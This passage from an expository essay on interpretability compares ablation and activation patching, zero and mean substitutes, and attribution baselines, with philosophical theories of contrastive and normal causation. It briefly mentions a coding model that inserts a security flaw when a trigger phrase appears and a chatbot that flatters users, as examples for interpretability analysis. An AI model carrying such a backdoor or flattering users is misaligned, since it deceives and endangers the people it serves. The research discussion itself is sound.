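Ablation and patching can have very different effects because the constant part of αᵢ cancels in the patching formula but not in the ablation formula. However large the constant is, it doesn't affect any patching result. In the warning example with a threshold of 2, ablation changes the decision and patching doesn't. The opposite happened in the earlier example of two components that each contributed −0.5 to the answer "no", where patching either one flipped the answer and ablating either one didn't.

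Small transformers trained on an artificial task also show the difference. The prompt lists pairs of keys and values, then gives a marker and a key, and the network has to supply the matching value. Marker A means the key is given as it appears in the list, while marker B means it is coded and the network must decode it first. In one network, patching the output of a single MLP between the two formats flipped the answer in 85 percent of cases. When the experimenter instead ablated the weights feeding the same site, the network still answered 57 percent of the prompts correctly. Someone who only patched would call this MLP decisive, although the ablation result might lead them to see it as one contributor among several.

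In another of these networks, a larger deletion reversed the type of error. Deleting part of one attention head's output made the network decode every key, including those that were already real. The network then gave the corresponding wrong answer on 93 percent of A prompts but still got 96 percent of B prompts right. Deleting part of the same layer's MLP as well made the network read every key literally. It then gave the corresponding wrong answer on 98 percent of B prompts and made almost no errors on A prompts. An experimenter could conclude from the smaller deletion that the head helps the network read keys literally, and from the larger one that the head and the MLP together help it decode them.

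The constant part helps explain the reversal. The larger deletion shifted the score by 6.3 on average over the two formats, while the average score was only 4.2 from the point where the decision changes. In the simplified model, replacing the deleted parts with their average over the two formats would have avoided this shift.

The additive picture has limits in a real network because ablating a head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Over 39 ablations of one or more components, the simplified model predicted the ablated network's answers less well as this interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 ablations had suggested a clear cut-off between good and bad predictions, but it disappeared when the experimenter added the other 25.

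### Grammar units in seven models

Several recent papers check a zero ablation by repeating it with mean activations. The strength of this check depends on how far the means are from zero.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They used half the pairs to select the 1 percent of units (single numbers in the residual stream) whose activations differed most in size between the two kinds of sentence. They then ablated these units and measured accuracy on the other half, meaning how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

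| Substitute | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The selected units look about equally important under both substitutes. But showing that these particular units matter also requires comparing them with random ones, and the difference between the two groups shrinks by almost two thirds under mean ablation. It shrinks similarly when the team removes more of the model. Setting 5 percent of units to zero lowers accuracy by 15.17 points for the selected units and 12.72 for random ones.

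The team also checked whether the two substitutes caused the largest falls on the same phenomena. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five of the models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues explain that the correlations are high in the five models because their mean activations are within about 0.0001 of zero, whereas those in GPT-2 XL are often well away from zero.

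This is expected given the split, but it makes the check weaker than the correlations suggest. Replacing an activation with 0.0001 is almost the same experiment as replacing it with 0. The team's "mean" is also a single number, averaged over all units in all layers. If one unit always outputs 5 and another always outputs −5, their pooled mean is zero, so replacing their activations with that mean removes both constants, just as zero ablation does. The high correlations therefore can't show that the constant parts of the units are unimportant. Testing that would require replacing each unit's activation with that unit's own mean.

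The pooled mean may also explain why random units did so much more damage. It can be far from the normal value of any particular unit, so inserting it can disrupt the model. The two substitutes are almost identical in five of the models, so nearly all of the extra damage must come from Gemma and GPT-2 XL. If the other five models stayed the same, the fall for random units must have grown by about 14 points on average in those two. Gemma also had the largest effect under zero ablation, at 20.91 points, so the choice of substitute matters in the model with the strongest evidence.

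The work's main conclusion, that different kinds of grammatical agreement share units, is better supported because it comes from comparing the sets of selected units, which doesn't involve ablation. It still depends on another reference, the ungrammatical sentence in each pair.

### Circuits under each component's own mean

Li and Subramani ran a more demanding check on their task circuits. They replaced each component's activation at each prompt position with its mean at that position, averaged over altered prompts for the same task. They tested circuits of individual MLP neurons as well as circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs, and searched for both kinds with EAP-IG and RelP, which approximate the effect of patching. The table shows how many more points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's.

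| Units in the circuit | Search method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Under both zero and mean ablation, the neuron circuits are specific to their tasks and the circuits of whole components mostly aren't. Across pairs of tasks, accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for whole components, and at 0.86 (EAP-IG) and 0.80 (RelP) for neurons. Individual figures changed more than these averages, and for EAP-IG neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, the difference grew from 19.9 to 32.2 points.

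The agreement may be partly because these ablations remove a lot at once. A circuit of whole components typically contained tens of heads and MLPs, and an ablation of that size can exceed the model's margin whichever substitute is used, as in the warning example with a threshold of 4.5. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence about ablating a single head, where the margin is more likely to fall between the amounts that the two substitutes remove.

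Other choices mattered far more than the substitute. Moving from whole components to neurons raised the difference from almost nothing to nearly 30 points and reversed the conclusion about whether circuits are specific. The search method also had a large effect. For whole components, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

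### Five heads for arithmetic

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of a small set of heads, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads separately would take a long time, so they ran the model 100 times, each time setting a different 2 percent of the heads to zero, and recorded its score on school mathematics problems. They then estimated each head's effect with a regression that assumes only a few heads matter, and ablated the five heads with the largest estimated effects under both references. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

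| Substitute | School mathematics | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |

The differences between the rows are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Setting five random heads to zero lowered the score on the mathematics problems by only about 6 points and did not lower the arithmetic score, so the comparison with random heads is reassuring here, at least for zero ablation.

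The split suggests why the two substitutes agree. Two of the five heads account for most of the damage, and other researchers had already found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A head that passes on a number has to produce different outputs for different sums, so the varying part of its output should be large. Mean ablation and zero ablation both remove that part.

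But Bair and colleagues chose the five heads by zero ablation and then tested them with mean ablation. This shows that the heads' effect is robust, but a search that used mean ablation throughout might have found others. Their method also sometimes returned what they call universal heads, which they filtered out because ablating them harms many tasks. One such head, in the first layer, attends almost entirely to the special token that opens every prompt. That token is always the same, so the head's output should be nearly constant. Zero-ablating this head lowered scores on coding tasks by 47 points. Mean ablation would probably do much less damage, because it would leave most of the head's output in place.

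In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights, rather than activations, to zero and compared the resulting errors with the symptoms of people whose brain damage affects their language. Setting the weights to their mean gave qualitatively similar results. This may be another comparison of two nearly equal substitutes, because trained weights usually average close to zero. Setting weights to their mean also doesn't set the component's output to its mean, since the output still depends on the input. Roll and colleagues describe the damage as "a controlled stress test of model behavior" and don't treat it as evidence of what a component normally does.

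### Choosing heads by contrast and testing them by deletion

Many experiments use one reference to find components and another to test them. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that appear when training turns an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length. They found them by contrasting the openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the molecular". They then set between five and ten of these heads to zero and retested the reasoning model on mathematics competitions. For comparison, they did the same with heads that were active only in the original model and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions. These are the scores for the smaller and larger of two models:

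| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 16.6 | 59.0 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Original model's heads | 23.3 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

The comparison is less clear than Park and colleagues suggest when they interpret the losses in the smaller model as evidence that the reasoning heads are functionally important. In that model, the reasoning heads matter more than the original model's heads on AIME but less on AMC. In the larger model, no group makes much difference. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a change of 3.3 points corresponds to one question.

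The theorem gives a reason to expect such mixed results. Contrasting two openings selects heads whose outputs differ between them, but zero ablation measures the effect of removing a head's whole output, including the constant part. A head can therefore stand out in the contrast but be dispensable, or matter when deleted without standing out in the contrast. The trivia heads may be an example of the second case. When the smaller model scores zero on everything, it has probably stopped producing usable answers. Zero ablation alone can't show whether those heads carried information about the problems or a constant that later layers need.

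The same ambiguity affects a result about hazardous knowledge. In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found that setting a single head to zero reduced accuracy to about 25 percent, the level of guessing, on both the WMDP questions and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Other abilities hardly changed. Bair and colleagues think the head is more likely to handle the multiple-choice format, since it is just as important for questions on harmless subjects. A developer might mistake it for the place where the model stores its knowledge of weapons.

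Mean ablation could help decide between these explanations if the average is taken over the WMDP questions. These questions all have the same format, so a head that only responds to the format should have nearly the same output on each one. Replacing that output with its average would leave accuracy almost unchanged. The output of a head that supplies knowledge about particular pathogens or chemicals would have to vary from question to question, so the same replacement should lower accuracy.

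## What could justify one reference over another

Researchers who defend a reference usually appeal to one of six criteria. They may argue that it is independent of the actual input, gives a neutral output, or is typical of the data. They may also argue that it is the smallest change that alters the result, the substitute that damages the model least, or an alternative that somebody could bring about. All six are reasonable, but each fails in some cases, and some conflict.

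### Six criteria and their hard cases

A substitute that depends on the input can put back the information that a tester wants to remove. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A good attribution method gives the snow the highest scores. But if a tester cuts out the snow and has a generative model fill the gap realistically, the result will be more snow, so the prediction stays the same and the correct attribution looks wrong. A substitute that doesn't depend on the input would prevent this. But requiring one would be wrong for the earlier audit of reoffending scores, where the most useful baseline was the defendant's own record with one entry changed.

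A model that outputs only "pass" or "fail" has no neutral reference, because every input gets one or the other. Researchers can also mistake a reference for neutral. When *Back to the Baseline* tested images that consisted entirely of a common baseline, the model still confidently predicted a class for most of them.

Typical references can't reveal the effect of anything that all typical inputs share. Suppose every conversation with a chatbot begins with the same hidden instruction from its developer. Comparing two ordinary conversations can't reveal the instruction's effect, however strongly it shapes the answers. The developer would need a reference conversation without the instruction, which never occurs in ordinary use.

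The smallest change that alters the result is the basis of counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected applicant what would have led to approval. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate the idea with a model of three yes/no features that answers "yes" if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0, so the total is exactly 0.5. Changing either x₁ or x₂ to 0 reverses the answer, so the two features look equally important, although x₁ supplies four fifths of the total. If x₃ is also 1, the total is 0.6 and changing x₂ alone no longer reverses the answer. When features have different units, someone must also decide how large a change in income is equivalent to a year of employment.

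Optimal ablation chooses the constant that does the least damage. This criterion failed in the earlier example of a coding model that inserts a security flaw. When every prompt contained the trigger phrase, the least damaging constant left the flaw in place.

The last criterion suits people who need advice. An applicant can pay off a debt but can't become younger, so comparing her with a younger applicant doesn't help her. She can't change her ethnic group either, but an explanation limited to what she can change would leave out the feature that an auditor most needs to examine. The bank could remove ethnic group from its model, so the references this criterion allows depend on whose decision the explanation is meant to inform.

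### Two criteria that conflict

It is sometimes impossible to combine independence and typicality. In the earlier example, half the borrowers have a mortgage and pay interest on it, and the other half do neither. A researcher wants to remove the interest entry and keep the mortgage entry.

If the substitute is independent of the borrower, it says "pays interest" with some probability q, whoever the borrower is. A borrower with a mortgage then gets an impossible record with probability 1 − q, and a borrower without one gets an impossible record with probability q. The share of impossible records is

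½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

whatever q is. The only way to avoid impossible records is to give interest to everyone with a mortgage and to nobody else. But that restores the original entry for every borrower, so it removes nothing.

Real features are rarely so closely linked, so the conflict is usually a matter of degree. *Back to the Baseline* measured this conflict in image classifiers. It scored each baseline on how far the model's raw outputs fell as the baseline replaced the image, and on how far the altered images were from the nearest ordinary image in the model's internal features. Among the standard baselines, those that removed more information also produced stranger images, and none did well on both measures.

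As a compromise, the paper proposes using a search to find an image that brings the activations just before the model's last layer close to zero. The image looks very different from one model to another. It achieved a better trade-off than the standard baselines, but the search directly minimizes the activations that produce the model's outputs, so a good score for removing information was almost guaranteed.

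### Why this rather than that

Philosophers who study causation have faced the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of Adam, who is hungry and eats an apple. His hunger caused him to eat the apple rather than toss it aside, but it didn't cause him to eat the apple rather than a pear. Bas van Fraassen's 1980 work on contrastive explanation inspired the view that causal claims contrast the effect with an alternative.

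Causes can have contrasts too. Smoking a pack a day rather than not smoking may have caused Paul's lung cancer, but smoking a pack a day rather than two packs did not. Jonathan Schaffer combines both ideas and argues that causation relates four things: c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*.

This form fits activation patching closely. In the experiment with the Colosseum and the Louvre, c\* is the Louvre prompt and e\* is the answer "Paris". The full claim is that a component's activation on the Colosseum prompt, rather than on the Louvre prompt, caused the model to favour "Rome" rather than "Paris". On this view, "the component caused the answer" is incomplete rather than false, and two researchers who disagree about it may be assuming different contrasts.

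Peter Lipton added that a good contrastive explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. This supports using matched prompts, because a component that does the same thing in both runs can't explain why their answers differ.

Many philosophers still hold that causation relates only a cause and an effect. Some place the contrast in the explanation instead, as part of what the speaker wants to understand. This dispute matters little for choosing a reference, which requires specifying a contrast either way. The bigger limitation of contrastive theories is that they explain why a contrast is necessary but not which one to use. They support the claim that the ablation partly defines the task, but they don't help an auditor who doesn't yet have a question.

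### Comparing with what is normal

Another philosophical tradition does offer a way to choose a reference, which is to use what normally happens. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed in 1986 that people imagining how an event could have turned out differently tend to change its exceptional features and keep the routine ones.

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) applies this to causal judgments. In one of its stories, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The problem depended equally on both, yet people mostly blamed it on the professor.

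Perhaps people confuse causing something with being at fault. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 participants two stories with no one to blame. In one, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist approves it too, and the patient recovers. In the other, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch the battery at the same time, when only one of them is supposed to touch it. Participants rated from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) whether one factor or the other caused the outcome.

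| Story | Factor that broke a norm | Factor that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pens | 5.2 (professor) | 2.8 (assistant) |
| Drug | 3.9 (doctor) | 2.5 (pharmacist) |
| Wires | 4.9 (misplaced wire) | 2.7 (correctly placed wire) |

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this habit is useful because it directs attention to good targets for intervention. Moving the misplaced wire returns the machine to its design, whereas moving the other one might cause new problems. A change that makes an unusual situation more normal is also more likely to work elsewhere.

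The story about the wires is the closest to a neural network, but a trained network has no design like the machine's to specify the correct output of, say, attention head 9.9. A researcher can instead use a statistical norm, such as the head's average activation, or a norm for the model's behaviour, such as what its developers want it to do. These can lead to different references. If a chatbot flatters its users in nine conversations out of ten, flattery is statistically normal, and a reference drawn from ordinary conversations will mostly contain it. A developer who regards honest answers as the norm would use those as the reference instead.

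Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, turn the idea into a formal theory. A set of equations describes how each variable depends on the others, and a separate ranking orders possible situations from more to less normal. In their example, a homeowner's flowers die in hot, dry weather while she is away and her neighbour doesn't water them. The flowers would have survived if either the weather or the neighbour's behaviour had been different. People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the neighbour caused the flowers' death, because they rank the alternatives differently. Disputes about references often have this structure, as in the example of a day's pay, where everyone agreed on the formula but the three baselines gave three rankings.

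One objection is that causation is supposed to be objective, but norms bring in values. Hitchcock and Knobe cite evidence that they do. In one experiment, opponents of abortion and supporters of abortion rights made different causal judgments about acts meant to bring about the death of a fetus.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, and that norms enter only when people pick out particular factors as the causes. They add that a choice of norms can be criticized rationally. For example, a lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to defend her view of what was normal.

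Critics such as Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, want to keep norms out of causation altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traditional view on which an event has many causes and people mention the ones that interest them. Scientists visiting from Venus, where the atmosphere has no oxygen, might name oxygen as the cause of a fire without making a factual mistake.

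For attribution, the two sides lead to much the same advice. A model's output after each substitution is a fact, but choosing one substitution as the normal case can involve a value judgment. In the reoffending example, coding the minority as 1 and using a baseline of zero treats the majority as normal, so the whole effect of group appears in minority defendants' scores. The person who chose the coding may not have noticed making that judgment.

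### Could a benchmark decide?

Experiments can't easily show which reference gives the most accurate attributions. The usual tests of accuracy remove high-scoring features, and removing them also requires choosing a reference.

The popular deletion test replaces an image's pixels step by step, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and adds up the model's output over the steps. A lower total is better. *Back to the Baseline* compared attribution methods on such tests with 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations of a standard image classifier. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test depended heavily on the baseline.

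Suppose a model computes f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5), so the output is 8. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero scores x₁ at 3 and x₂ at 5, which ranks x₂ first, while the plain gradient scores them at 3 and 1, which ranks x₁ first.

| Replacement in the test | Outputs if x₁ goes first | Total | Outputs if x₂ goes first | Total | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5, then 0 | 5 | 3, then 0 | 3 | Integrated gradients from zero |
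| One less than the actual value | 5, then 4 | 9 | 7, then 4 | 11 | Plain gradient |

Integrated gradients would win the second test too if its baseline were (0, 4), the test's replacement values. In a linear model, integrated gradients always gets the best possible total when its baseline matches the replacement values, because it then ranks features by exactly the drop in output that the test measures. Using the deletion test to choose a baseline is therefore circular, since the choice of replacement values already determines which baseline wins.

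*Back to the Baseline* proves a similar result for several methods. If the test replaces features with zero in a linear model, the best methods are integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and occlusion and RISE, which both hide parts of the image. If the test adds random noise, the paper concludes that the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. This second proof needs a correction, because its noise raises every feature on average, so the lowest total comes from starting with the features that have the lowest weights. The conclusion holds for noise that lowers features on average. In both cases, the best order still depends on the replacement.

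Testing on models with a known mechanism doesn't fully settle which reference to use. Even for the compiled program that counted x's, whose mechanism was known, the correct circuit depended on the ablation. A benchmark can show which reference best predicts a particular result, such as what happens when a bank changes one entry in an application, but someone still has to decide that this is the result that matters.

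### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail at questions people commonly use them to answer. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

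Suppose two models predict the benefit of a drug from the dose, and a patient takes 10 mg. In model A, the benefit rises by 0.5 for every milligram. In model B, it rises by 1 per milligram up to 7.5 mg and then falls by 1 per milligram. Both models predict a benefit of 5 at 10 mg and 0 without the drug. With a baseline of no drug, the dose must therefore score 5 in both to satisfy completeness. But the patient wants to know whether to take more, and she can't learn that from the score, because a higher dose would increase the predicted benefit in model A and reduce it in model B.

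The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose somebody tries to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near an input, using only the attribution scores. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does equally well. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, which includes most neural networks. It also requires the baseline to reach beyond the range of changes the question is about, as a black image usually does.

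These are worst cases, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for one family of very simple curves, the score still has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the scores predicted the effects of small changes to a feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method worked well on images. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum value as the baseline than with zeros, though there was no way to know this in advance.

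The scores are accurate, since in both models taking 10 mg rather than nothing raises the predicted benefit by 5. But the theorem rules out using that comparison to answer a different question, such as the patient's. With a baseline of 11 mg, the score would be −0.5 in model A and 1 in model B, and from that she could learn what she wanted to know. The theorem doesn't cover this baseline, which lies within the range she is asking about.

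Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent can change the output by 1 percent. She can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detecting such an effect in five tries. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that detecting it with over 90 percent probability takes about 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially as features are added.

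The theorem does not apply here because the auditor no longer has to infer the model's behaviour from a summary. She still uses altered inputs as references, but the task determines which ones.

### Reporting several references

A practical alternative to finding a single correct reference is to repeat the analysis with several. Researchers would report each reference with the question it answers, and treat a finding as general only if it holds for all of them. For the drug, they could report one score against no dose and one against 9 mg. In model A these are 5 and 0.5, so the drug raises the predicted benefit in both comparisons. In model B they are 5 and −1, so researchers could claim only that the predicted benefit is higher than with no dose and lower than with 9 mg.

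Mothilal and colleagues show what can happen without such a check, using a model with more than 200 features that predicts hospital admission. DiCE, which searches for small changes that reverse the prediction, gave the most importance to features recorded at triage. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the patient's record, favoured the patient's main complaint, and SHAP favoured demographic features. An analyst who used only one method could have described the model as depending mainly on the patient's condition or mainly on demographics. The methods differ in more than their references, but the case supports the recommendation to use several references.

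A result that changes with the reference may still be correct. The heads that copy "Mary" matter when the contrast changes the names, even though they don't respond to a change of language. The researcher should limit the claim to that contrast rather than discard the heads. Some instability also has causes other than the reference. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time.

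Agreement between references can also mislead, because they may share a flaw. The insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting with an image made entirely of the baseline and restoring the highest-scoring pixels first. In *Back to the Baseline*, the ranking of methods was much more stable across baselines on this test than on the deletion test, largely because the baselines had the same defect. All of them produced strange starting images, and about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the model's usual range. The test favored whichever attribution method brought the model back to familiar images in the fewest steps.

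Choosing references with different weaknesses is therefore better than simply using many. Mean ablation adds little to zero ablation when the means are close to zero. A matched prompt and a fitted constant are a more informative pair, since the prompt can insert false information and the constant can repair the model. Even these may both mislead if the procedure itself is at fault. For example, removing redundant components one at a time can make each look unimportant under every reference.
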